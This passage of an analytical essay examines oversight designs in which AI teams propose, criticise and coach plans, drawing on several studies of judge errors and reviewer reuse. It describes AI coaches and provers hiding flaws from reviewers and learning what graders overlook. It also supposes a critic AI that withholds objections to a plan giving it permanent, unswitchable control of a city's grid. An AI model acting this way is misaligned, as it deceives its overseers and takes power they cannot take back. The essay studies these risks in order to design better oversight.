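Another commenter argued that holding the test back is not always better than training on it. Ordinary training may already make an AI more or less likely to pass, so the AIs it produces are not special. On this view, the developer should compare how each approach affects the share of AIs that are aligned, how often misaligned ones pass and how many attempts the developer can make.

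In his post, MacDermott concedes that developers' search is not purely random, because they use the scores of earlier ideas to choose what to try next. But he thinks it is still closer to random drawing than to training on the test, and says that overfitting to held-out data is much less of a problem in practice.

Both sides could be right about different tests. The employer should keep team C out of training if hiding a flaw from it is much easier than fixing the flaw. But if hiding the flaw is almost as hard, training against team C could produce more good plans.

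The cost of another attempt also matters. In MacDermott's example, only 18 per cent of AIs pass, so the developer must train five or six on average to get one that passes. Training that many large AI systems could be ruinously expensive, but asking for another plan may cost very little. In the illustration, team C passes 55 plans out of 100, so the employer needs to ask for fewer than two on average to get one that passes.

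MacDermott also accepts that the test may be too weak to help much. If 1 per cent of AIs are aligned and an aligned AI is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, an AI that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. He suggests combining several independent tests. Passing ten such tests would raise the chance to about 91 per cent, but if the tests overlapped so much that they were worth only two independent ones, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

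### How team A's indifference leaks away

Even if team C's verdict never affects team A's pay, team A can learn about team C in other ways. The employer might tell team A why team C rejected its plan, or publish the verdict in a report that later becomes part of an AI system's training data.

The judge learns from both team B's and team C's attacks, and team A's reward depends on that judge. The employer could use a different judge for team C's attacks.

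Selection is harder to notice because it doesn't involve any reward. Suppose 100 versions of team A each submit a flawed plan, and team C catches 80 per cent of the flaws from half the versions but only 20 per cent from the other half. If the employer keeps only the versions whose plans get past team C, 10 of the easily caught versions and 40 of the others remain. After another round, 2 and 32 are left. Team C's verdicts were never used as a reward, yet 94 per cent of the remaining versions are the kind that usually fools team C. A company would be selecting in the same way if it dropped the models whose plans failed the late review and kept developing the rest.

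Even without selection, team A may want its plan to be used, which would give it a stake in team C's verdict regardless of what the employer pays.

### Using the same reviewer again and again

A reviewer can become less reliable with repeated use, just as a holdout set can. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this for holdout sets using random data. They gave each case 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was no real pattern to find, and put 10,000 cases in the training set and another 10,000 in the holdout set. A simulated analyst then kept only the attributes that seemed to predict the label in the same direction in both sets.

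The analyst then combined the 500 strongest attributes into one classifier, which scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, although its true accuracy could not have been better than 50 per cent. The analyst had fitted the classifier to chance patterns in the holdout set by checking each attribute against it. Team A could learn to fool team C in the same way, by finding out which of its tricks team C misses.

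Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If the training and holdout results roughly agree, the analyst gets only the training result. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The required size of the holdout set grows roughly with the square root of the number of disagreements allowed (the budget), but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Allowing four times as many disagreements therefore takes about twice as much data, while asking more questions that produce no disagreement takes very little extra data.

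This suggests that team C should reveal as little as possible and that the employer should limit how many rejections team A can learn about. Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of a misleading result rises at most in proportion to the number of possible sequences of passes and rejections. Twenty reviews can produce over a million sequences, but only 211 if at most 2 of the reviews can be rejections. In the illustration, though, team C rejects 45 plans in every 100, so it would soon reach a low limit.

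Their guarantee also depends on random samples of data, and a team of reviewers is not a random sample. A statistician can collect new data when a holdout set has been reused too often to be reliable, but an employer who replaces team C with another copy of the same model gets a reviewer that can be fooled in the same ways.

### What "better equipped" can mean

Christiano doesn't say what advantage team C should have over the other teams. Team C could have more time or computing power, tools such as a grid simulator, or knowledge of how similar designs have failed. If an AI system wrote the plan, team C could also examine the system's internals, meaning the numbers it computes as it works. Extra time is easy to provide because team C reviews only the plans the employer is about to use.

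In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of tools help an investigator find hidden behaviours in AI models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

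With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it extra ways to prompt the model, such as writing the first words of the model's answer or having the model write the user's next message, a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. These tools made almost no difference by themselves. But when another AI model used them to try many varied prompts and passed the results to the investigator, the success rate rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

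Access to a model's internals helped less. Tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups of models. One such tool, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate across all the models to 22.3 per cent. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. An employer should therefore check whether team C can make good use of its extra access.

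The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Any advantage team C has on easy cases may likewise disappear when somebody has worked hard to hide a flaw.

A reviewer that is worse overall can still find things that a better one misses. When the investigator also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. But it found the models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the transcripts. So team C could also be useful because it looks in different places from team B.

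Researchers had planted behaviours in all of these models, and none of the models was defending a plan. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

### Why team C should not replace team B

If an employer with a strong team C made it the critic and dropped team B, team A would be rewarded for plans that get past team C and would prepare for its attacks. In the illustration, team C can explain 70 of the 80 flaws in the original plans. If team A repairs half of those 70 flaws and disguises the rest, 55 of the 100 plans are good, and no other team remains to catch the flaws in the other 45.

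To match the 82 per cent that the two teams achieve together, team A would have to repair about 88 per cent of the 70 flaws. A stronger critic would probably make team A repair more, since hiding flaws would be harder, but 88 per cent is a high rate to rely on. However, making team C the critic gives the employer 55 good plans instead of 45, which might be worthwhile if flawed plans do little harm.

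But the employer shouldn't save all its best people or models for team C. If team B is so weak that team A disguises every flaw instead of repairing it, 20 good plans and 80 flawed ones reach team C. With the same error rates as before, team C passes 18 good plans and 16 flawed ones, so only 53 per cent of the plans that pass are good.

Team B also has to attack every draft during team A's training, which may mean many thousands of attacks, so each attack must use few resources. Using team C that often would take a lot of resources and give team A many more chances to learn how to beat it.

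### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Team C's 80 per cent catch rate has to hold for the plans that team B has already passed. Suppose team B catches 60 of 100 flawed plans and team C would catch 80 of the same 100. If the teams make their mistakes independently, team C catches 32 of the 40 that team B missed. But if team C catches the same 60 as team B and 20 others, it catches only 20 of those 40.

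Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

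Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41).

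Adding more reviewers helps surprisingly little when they share mistakes. If k reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once.

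Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The leading models' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models.

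A simple model shows what such correlations could do to team C. If team B and team C each miss a share m of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, team C misses a flaw that team B has missed with probability

m + ρ(1 − m).

The table applies this to the 50 good and 50 flawed plans that team B passes, with m = 0.2. Team C still wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good plans. The last row shows the results if team A prepares for team C.

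| Situation | Flawed plans caught | Good plans left | Flawed plans left | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 74% | 45 | 13 | 78% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 35% | 45 | 32 | 58% |
| Team A prepares for team C | 20% | 45 | 40 | 53% |

With a correlation of 0.56, blind spots shared by teams B and C do almost as much damage as team A preparing for team C. Team A chooses disguises that fool team B, and if team C resembles team B, many of them will fool team C too, even if team A never considered team C.

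The correlations come from choosing between responses, so they may differ for flaws in plans. The row for 0.07 is probably too optimistic as well, because it assumes that both teams are equally good at catching flaws. The smaller models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

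An equally capable model from a different family may be a better choice. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when they checked answers from a model outside their own family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. But Hossain and colleagues' results show that even leading models from different companies can share many errors.

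The employer can estimate the overlap by planting flaws in some plans, giving those plans to both teams and counting how many of team B's misses team C catches. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. But the estimate will probably overstate team C's ability, because the flaws that team A disguised have already got past team B and may be harder to spot than planted ones.

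## A third team that coaches the proposer before it submits

Christiano's post on Arbital also describes a coaching design, in which team C advises team A before it submits a plan. Team A works for a plausibility reward, and team C receives a penalty if the judge accepts a plan that team B then overturns.

This arrangement is attractive because team A still has no reason to design its plan to defeat team B. A good coach would also reduce rejections, because team A would submit fewer flawed plans.

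### From first draft to penalty

For the grid design, team C could read team A's draft, notice that grading stops after the first year and advise team A to keep the graders on. Team A then submits its final version, and the judge reads it without seeing any criticism. If the judge rejects it, team A earns nothing and the process ends. If the judge accepts it, the employer pays team A, and team B attacks the design. If the attack changes the judge's mind, the employer drops the design and penalises team C.

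Christiano describes this in only three sentences, so some of these steps are guesses. He doesn't say whether team C sees a draft or only gives general guidance, whether team A has to follow the advice, or even who receives the coaching. The natural reading is team A, since the coaching comes before team A makes its suggestion. But he says the coaching is meant to make the employer less likely to accept a "bad" plan by accident, and coaching the judge would serve that purpose too.

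The incentives are also incomplete. Christiano mentions a penalty for team C but no reward. He wants team C to prevent bad plans but penalises it only for plans that team B's criticism overturns, so team C isn't penalised for a flaw that team B can't explain to the judge.

### Four ways to avoid the penalty

Suppose team C has noticed the gap in the grading and expects team B to notice it too. Team C can avoid the penalty in four ways.

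- It can have the flaw repaired, by persuading team A to keep the graders on.
- It can expose the flaw, by persuading team A to state on the first page that grading stops after a year. The judge then rejects the design on first reading, and team B never has to attack it.
- It can hide the flaw, by showing team A how to spread the end of grading across a long schedule that team B can't explain to the judge.
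- It can spoil the plan, by making it so long, dull or expensive that the judge turns it down whatever its merits.

The employer wants only the first two. Spoiling is the easiest of the four, since it works on every plan and team C doesn't have to find any flaws. The employer would at least notice it, because no plan would pass review.

Hiding is more worrying. Christiano preferred the plausibility reward because nobody had shaped the plan to get past team B, but the penalty gives team C, the most capable of the three teams, a reason to do so.

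### Rewarding the coach for plans that stand

The employer can stop the spoiling by paying team C when a plan stands. Let V be the reward for a plan that the judge accepts and team B fails to overturn, and L the loss for a plan that team B overturns. If team C thinks there is a probability q that team B will overturn a plan, letting the plan go forward earns it on average

(1 − q)V − qL.

Keeping the plan from being accepted earns zero. Team C therefore backs the plan when

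q < V/(V + L).

With no reward (V = 0), the threshold is zero, so team C gains by spoiling every plan that carries any risk. With V = L, it backs plans that are more likely to stand than to be overturned. With L = 5V, it backs only plans with less than a one-in-six chance of being overturned.

A large loss can bring the spoiling back if team B is good at attacking good plans. If team B persuades the judge to reject one good plan in five and L = 5V, even a perfect plan is too risky for team C to back.

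The reward doesn't stop the hiding, though. A well-hidden flaw has a q close to zero, so team C earns about V for it, the same as for a repair. Exposing a flaw earns nothing, because the judge rejects the plan. The reward that stops the spoiling therefore also makes team C less willing to expose flaws, even though exposing them is one of the two things the employer wanted.

What the employer can do is make hiding risky. Suppose repairing a flaw takes k points' worth more effort than hiding it, and team B sees through a hidden flaw with probability h. Repairing earns V − k and hiding earns (1 − h)V − hL, so repairing is better when

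h(V + L) > k.

If V and L are both 10 and k is 3, team B has to spot more than 15 per cent of hidden flaws. If L is 50, 5 per cent is enough, but h could be even smaller than that, because team C is better equipped than team B and can choose where to hide the flaws.

### Two coaches with a perfect record

In the earlier example with 100 plausible plans, 20 were good, 60 had flaws that team B could explain, and 20 had flaws it couldn't. The table shows what happens to these plans with different coaches, if team A follows all the advice and team B never spots a hidden flaw.

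| What the coach does | Good plans that stand | Flawed plans that stand | Good share | Plans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coach | 20 | 20 | 50% | 60 |
| Repairs 24, exposes 24, hides 12 | 44 | 32 | 58% | 0 |
| Repairs 12, exposes 12, hides 36 | 32 | 56 | 36% | 0 |
| Exposes all 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| Spoils all 100 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

None of the four coaches pays a penalty. An employer who looked only at the overturned plans would think all four coaches were equally good, although one leaves the employer with more flawed plans than good ones. If the employer pays V for each plan that stands, the coach that mostly hides flaws earns 88V and the one that repairs more earns 76V.

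Exposing flaws saves time for team B and the judge, but it doesn't improve the share of good plans, because team B would have eliminated the same plans later. The share improves only if the coach repairs enough of the flawed plans it doesn't expose. With these numbers, it must repair more than half of them, the same threshold that decided between the two rewards for team A. The coach in the second row repairs 24 of 36, and the coach in the third row repairs 12 of 48.

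The 20 plans with unexplainable flaws remain in every row except the last. A coach that can find those flaws has no incentive to mention them, because it will never be penalized for them.

### Better answers from critics that are poor judges

Several groups have trained AI models to improve another model's work. Unlike in Christiano's design, these groups could usually check whether the final answer was right, so their coaches gained nothing by hiding an error. The experiments are therefore most useful as evidence about how coaches repair and expose errors.

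In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for programming problems. One model wrote a program, the critic commented on it, and the first model revised the program. The critic received a reward if the revised program passed its tests. Both roles started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, but only the critic was trained.

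On a set of difficult competition problems, the programmer solved 7.88 per cent alone, 11.76 per cent with one round of advice from the trained critic, and 15.15 per cent with three rounds.

Much of this gain came from giving less harmful advice. Before the reward-based training, Xie and colleagues had taught the critic to imitate critiques written with the help of test results. Its advice then turned wrong programs into right ones in 3.52 per cent of cases but spoiled right programs in 3.03 per cent, so it achieved almost nothing overall. After the reward-based training, the figures were 4.73 and 0.85 per cent, which means about two thirds of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right programs.

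The same reward-based training made the critic's advice more useful but hardly improved its ability to tell right programs from wrong ones. Its macro-F1 score rose from 68.55 to 69.10 out of 100.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this split directly in *Critique-RL*, using mathematics problems. They first tried several rewards for the critic that were based only on the revised answer. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, or on how much it improved on the first one, the critic became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers as they were. They then gave the critic 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic fixed more errors, but it also pushed the other model to abandon more correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse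 at judging the other.

To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. In the second, it earned a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict. The table gives the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on competition-style problems. Without a critic, the model got 36.9 per cent right.

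| How the critic learned | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts on first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for the revision (an earlier method, Retroformer) | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| Reward for the revision (Xie and colleagues' method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Reward for the verdict, then for both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

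The two-stage critic produced 2.5 points more right answers than the better of the two critics rewarded only for revisions, but 13.5 points more correct verdicts. The revised answers alone would have shown little of the difference in how well the two critics judged.

This matters for a coach because most of its job depends on judgment. A coach that can't tell good plans from bad ones can't know which flaws to expose, and its estimate of q will be too poor for the reward V and the loss L to guide it. A coach whose advice improves plans may still be unable to tell which ones are bad, so an employer should test its verdicts separately, for instance on plans with planted flaws.

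The two abilities, judging answers and giving advice, support each other. When Xi and colleagues told the critics which answers were wrong, so that they only had to give advice, the two-stage critic still did best. When they dropped the reward for verdicts from the second stage, along with a rule that kept the critic close to its first-stage behaviour, the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8 to 77.7 per cent and the share of correct revised answers fell from 48.6 to 47.3 per cent.

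### When the coach needs to know more than the proposer

Christiano wants team C to be better equipped than team A. Xie and colleagues found that this isn't always necessary, since their critic also improved programs by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models likewise gave useful advice to much more capable ones. The adviser received the same reward as the advised model's final answer.

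On a tax-filing task, the adviser commented on a draft calculation before the other model revised it. GPT-4.1 mini alone was right 64.8 per cent of the time. An untrained adviser lowered this to 52.0 per cent, and a trained one raised it to 76.8 per cent. The trained adviser, without further training, also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. There were only 25 test cases, so these figures are rough, but the drop caused by untrained advice is large enough to take seriously.

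The adviser had learned something about the tax rules that the other models had not. Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain on mathematics problems, where the advised model had already learned the material well and the adviser had nothing to add.

Research ideas show a similar pattern. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models run a thought experiment on a draft hypothesis, criticise its novelty and feasibility, and revise it. Other models then scored the result out of 10. A small model's scores rose by 0.61 points, while those of two leading models changed by +0.14 and −0.06, which is within the noise. The overall gain disappeared when the comparison was with models given the same computing time without these steps. The models criticised their own drafts, so the result is weak evidence about a coach with better tools, but it suggests that a strong team A will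 gain little from a coach that only repeats team A's own checks.

### Learning what the grader notices

A coach can hide a flaw only if it knows what team B and the judge are likely to miss, but nobody has to tell it this. Asawa and colleagues tested whether an adviser could work out a grader's wishes from rewards alone. A model wrote reviews for five users, each of whom wanted a particular length between 10 and 1,000 words. Neither the adviser nor the writing model knew these lengths. The adviser saw only its reward, which was 1 for an exact match and lower the further the review was from the right length.

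After training, the average reward was 0.94. In a second test, users wanted different reading levels and another AI model graded the reviews, which matched the right level 99.6 per cent of the time. The trained adviser did better than a prompt that listed everyone's preferences. Training also worked without a hint that length mattered, but it then took 20 passes through the training examples instead of 5.

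This skill is useful for writing reviews, but it is worrying in a coach that the employer penalises according to team B's success. After enough plans, team C could learn what team B overlooks, just as the adviser learned how long each review should be.

An older experiment comes closest to showing a hidden flaw in action. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. The team wanted solutions that were both right and easy to check, which a coach might also be asked to produce.

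Researchers trained one model, the prover, to play two roles, while a much smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions. The prover got the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, using the known answers to identify the wrong ones.

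The helpful prover is the coach an employer wants, and the sneaky prover is one that hides flaws. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover went from making several obvious mistakes to making a single subtle one, such as a wrong step in turning a word problem into an equation. People also became worse at spotting the errors, though Kirchner and colleagues say this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

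As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people could check its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training and were right much more often. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

All of that depended on known answers. In another version, the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was right, which is closer to how the employer would pay team C. Kirchner and colleagues let each round of training run until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and eventually some weren't fooled in the full 8,000 steps. But the verifiers improved because they trained on examples the researchers knew were wrong. An employer who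 can't test plans has no such examples of the coach's successful tricks for team B to learn from.

The verifier's size also affected training, which became unstable when the verifier was trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. If they are right, making team C a copy of team B with better tools would be a mistake.

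Kirchner and colleagues named training without known answers as a next step, and Kenton and colleagues did this in 2026 by training a proposer against a critic. Kirchner and colleagues also suggested using a separate model to rewrite a correct but unintelligible solution as a clear proof. A coach that worked this way would be a translator. It could do its job without changing team A's plan, but it would still choose which parts to make clear.

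### Coaches that grade their own pupils

A coach's advice will look excellent if the coach also grades the revised proposal. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reviewing proposals for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. One AI agent reviewed short proposals and suggested changes, another revised them, and the first agent then judged the new versions. The acceptance rate rose from about 33 to 99 per cent after one revision.

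Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of real improvement, but the reviewing agent was not a reliable judge. They also tested it on accepted proposals that they had damaged by deleting sentences, shuffling the rest and replacing exact details with vague ones. A single reviewer, as used for the revisions, rejected only 58 per cent of these. A fuller version, with two reviewers and further checks, rejected 47 per cent. The damaged proposals still described good science, and observatories don't publish the proposals they reject. Even so, approval from a reviewer that accepts so many damaged proposals doesn't show that the revised ones are good.

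*HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them after comments from an AI reviewer. The reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 by the end. Clarity rose most, by 2.1 points, while the credibility of the method rose by 1.4 and novelty by only 0.3. This was despite the reviewer most often asking for extra checks on the results, which improve the substance of a paper. A coach that mostly makes plans clearer helps team B find flaws, but it also makes flawed plans more appealing to the judge.

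### Why the proposer would take the advice

The 100-plan example assumed that team A follows all of team C's advice. But team A earns its reward when the judge likes the plan on first reading, and some advice makes that less likely.

Team A would refuse to expose a flaw, because the judge would then reject the plan. It might also refuse to repair one. Suppose the grid design has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, and an 80 per cent chance once it includes the cost of permanent graders. If acceptance earns 10 points, the repair lowers team A's average score by one point. Hiding the flaw doesn't lower its score, since the judge wasn't going to notice it anyway. Team A is therefore most willing to take advice on hiding flaws, which is the advice the employer least wants it to get.

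This changes what team C will do. If the coach that repairs 24 flaws can't get team A to expose another 24, the judge accepts the plans containing the unexposed flaws, team B overturns them, and the coach receives 24 penalties. The coach could avoid the penalties by hiding those 24 flaws instead. There would then be 44 good plans and 56 flawed ones, so the good share would fall from 58 to 44 per cent.

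In experiments, AI models usually accept criticism. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one agent proposes biological explanations for an unexpected finding and another criticises them. Of the critic's 332 separate demands, the proposer conceded 61 per cent, disputed 27 per cent, partly addressed 9 per cent and ignored 3 per cent.

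Most of the effect came from the first round. After one round of criticism, the share of explanations that had changed was 34.5 percentage points higher than would be expected by chance from repeated runs of the same system. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. But when Byun and colleagues repeated the run with one round, between 58 and 76 per cent of the explanations came out differently, whereas without criticism they came out the same every time. The criticism clearly changed the proposer's explanations, but how it changed them depended a good deal on chance, and nobody knows whether the new explanations were better.

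Proposers may also take advice on details more easily than on the main idea. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run of an automated research system, and the system adopted most of them. In every run, the advice changed how the system compared or measured things. In one, the critic pointed out that a supposed finding was a mathematical certainty. But the advice never changed the system's choice of research question. A coach may likewise struggle to change a grid design if the flaw is the decision to let an AI run the grid alone.

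None of these proposers was rewarded for making a plausible first impression, so they lost nothing by giving way, and their cooperation is weak evidence about team A. A model trained for a long time to be plausible could learn to thank the coach and change nothing that matters. Wang and colleagues saw a harmless form of this when their writing agent sometimes answered criticism with superficial edits. They also found that the agent changed unrelated passages, including correct ones, when the reviewer didn't quote the exact words at fault. Requiring the reviewer to quote them made the revisions noticeably more precise.

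### Making the advice count

The employer could give team A a bonus for plans that survive team B. In the example with the graders, a bonus of more than 1.25 points would make the repair worthwhile if team B would otherwise be certain to catch the flaw. But team A would then care about getting past team B, which the coaching design was meant to avoid.

Another option is to require team A to make every change that team C asks for, so that team A could no longer refuse to expose or repair a flaw. But team C would then in effect write the final plan, for a survival reward. If it preferred hiding flaws to repairing them, nobody could stop it. It might be safer to let team C insist on additional tests and safeguards but not reorganise the plan. For example, it could demand that the graders stay on, but couldn't scatter the end of grading across a schedule.

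The employer could also show the advice to the judge. If team C has written that nobody will grade the AI after the first year, team A has to address the point or explain why it hasn't. This lets team C expose a flaw without team A's consent. It also makes it harder for team C to tell team A how to hide one, although team C could disguise the instruction as a suggestion about layout. The drawback is that the judge no longer judges the plan alone. Team A earns its reward only if the plan still sounds good next to team C's comments, so it has a reason to learn what team C overlooks.

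Team B should also see team C's advice and team A's first draft. If the draft says in one sentence that grading stops after a year, and the final version spreads that change over twenty steps, team B can find it by comparing the two. Team C could then hide only flaws that were already hard to see in the draft.

Neither rule helps against a flaw that team C notices and keeps quiet about. To catch such flaws, the employer needs a later check by a reviewer that the coach can't anticipate. This is the late-attack design with another team replacing team C. Suppose this reviewer gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of the flawed plans and 10 per cent of the good ones, as team C did in the earlier illustration. The share of accepted plans that are good would rise from 58 to 86 per cent with the coach that repairs 24 flaws, and from 36 to 72 per cent with the coach that hides 36. These figures are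 optimistic, because the reviewer would be looking for flaws that a very capable coach had hidden.

The employer then has to decide whether to penalise the coach for what this reviewer finds. A penalty would make hiding flaws risky. With V = 10, L = 50 and k = 3, the coach would do better to repair flaws than to hide them if the reviewer caught just over 5 per cent of the hidden ones. But the coach would also learn a little about the reviewer from each penalty, and Asawa and colleagues' adviser shows how much a model can learn from rewards alone. To limit what the coach learns, the employer could penalise it only rarely and draw the reviewer at random from several different models.

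An employer with only one strong team has to choose between a coach and a late attacker. A perfect coach would repair all 60 explainable flaws but leave the 20 that team B can't explain, so 80 of the 100 plans would be good. The late attacker in the earlier illustration left 45 good plans and 10 flawed ones, so 82 per cent of the remaining plans were good. The perfect coach gives the employer many more good plans but also twice as many flawed ones, and a coach that hides even a few flaws does worse. A city that needs only one design for its grid should use the team as a late attacker.

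## When the teams care which plan is accepted

In every example so far, the teams receive points and want nothing else. Christiano doubts that assumption in his post on Arbital. Team B might want the employer to use a particular plan, and so criticize it less harshly. If team A knew that, it might write a plan that team B would like.

His remedy is to make the rewards large enough that both teams care much more about winning than about which plan the employer uses. He doesn't say how large they must be, but a small extension of the earlier payoff model gives a rough estimate.

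### A critic with a stake in the plan

Let W be team B's reward when the judge rejects the plan, and let S be what the plan's acceptance is worth to team B, for whatever reason. An attack succeeds with probability p and costs k in effort. If team B says nothing, the judge accepts the plan and team B gets S. If it attacks, it gets on average

pW + (1 − p)S − k.

This is more than S when

p(W − S) > k.

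So the prize for winning is W − S, because team B has to give up a plan it wanted.

Take an ordinary case in which W is 10, k is 1 and team B slightly prefers the grid design, a preference worth 3 points. If team B has an even chance of proving a flaw, attacking is worthwhile, since 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which is more than k. If the chance is only one in eight, 0.125 × 7 = 0.875, which is less than k, so team B keeps quiet. A critic with no stake would have objected, since 0.125 × 10 = 1.25. Raising W to 12 brings the objection back. A small stake therefore stops team B from raising the objections that are hardest to explain, and a modest increase in the reward can fix that. The employer should raise the penalty for empty objections in the same proportion, or team B will start to object on weaker grounds.

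Ties make a critic with a stake more reluctant, because team B then loses S and earns nothing. If an attack ends in a tie with probability t, team B attacks only when

pW − (p + t)S > k.

With W = 10, S = 3 and p = 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.4 if no attacks end in a tie and −0.1 if half do. An employer who suspects that a team cares which plan is accepted may therefore want to use ties sparingly.

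Team A's choice of plan changes too. Suppose it earns 10 points for a plan that survives, and a good plan takes 3 points' worth of effort while a flawed plan that appeals to team B takes none. If team B attacks the flawed plan and wins half the time, the flawed plan earns 5 points on average and the good plan earns 7 after effort, so team A does better with the good plan. If team B holds back, the flawed plan earns 10 and becomes the better choice. This can happen without any communication between the teams, because team A only has to guess what team B wants.

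The employer can't observe S directly. It could plant similar flaws in plans that team B would probably like and in plans that team B probably wouldn't, and compare how many flaws team B catches in each group. But the employer would have to guess team B's preferences, and the comparison fails if team B can tell a test from a plan that the employer is about to use.

### When no reward is large enough

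Suppose a version of the grid design would leave a copy of team B's model permanently in charge of the city's power, with no way for engineers to switch it off. Suppose also that team B values each year of control at 50 points and that the largest reward the employer can offer is 1,000 points. If team B cares about every future year equally, 20 years of control are worth as much as that reward. Permanent control is worth more, so W − S is negative and team B won't attack the plan, even if attacking is free and certain to succeed.

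A larger reward doesn't solve this, because the employer can offer only what it controls. A system with enough lasting power could take whatever the employer had offered, so S is at least as large as any W the employer could promise. Even a small chance of control could be worth a lot. If team B valued control at a million points, a 1 per cent chance of it would be worth 10,000.

The size of the reward needed depends heavily on how far ahead the system looks. If team B values each year a tenth less than the year before, all the years together are worth only 500 points, and a reward of 1,000 is enough again.

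It may be easier to lower S than to raise W. If the design expires after one year and engineers keep manual control throughout, team B can gain at most 50 points. Christiano's suggestion to restrict the range of proposals could do this by excluding any plan that gives an AI system power nobody can take back. However, the judge has to recognise such plans, and a route to lasting power could be the flaw team B is keeping quiet about.

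### Supervisors who can take a bribe

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analyses an organisation with three levels. A principal at the top hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor gets some information about it and writes a report.

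In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal can't tie anyone's pay to the true quality. A production engineer examines a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces. If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the principal can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and paying the worker according to the report.

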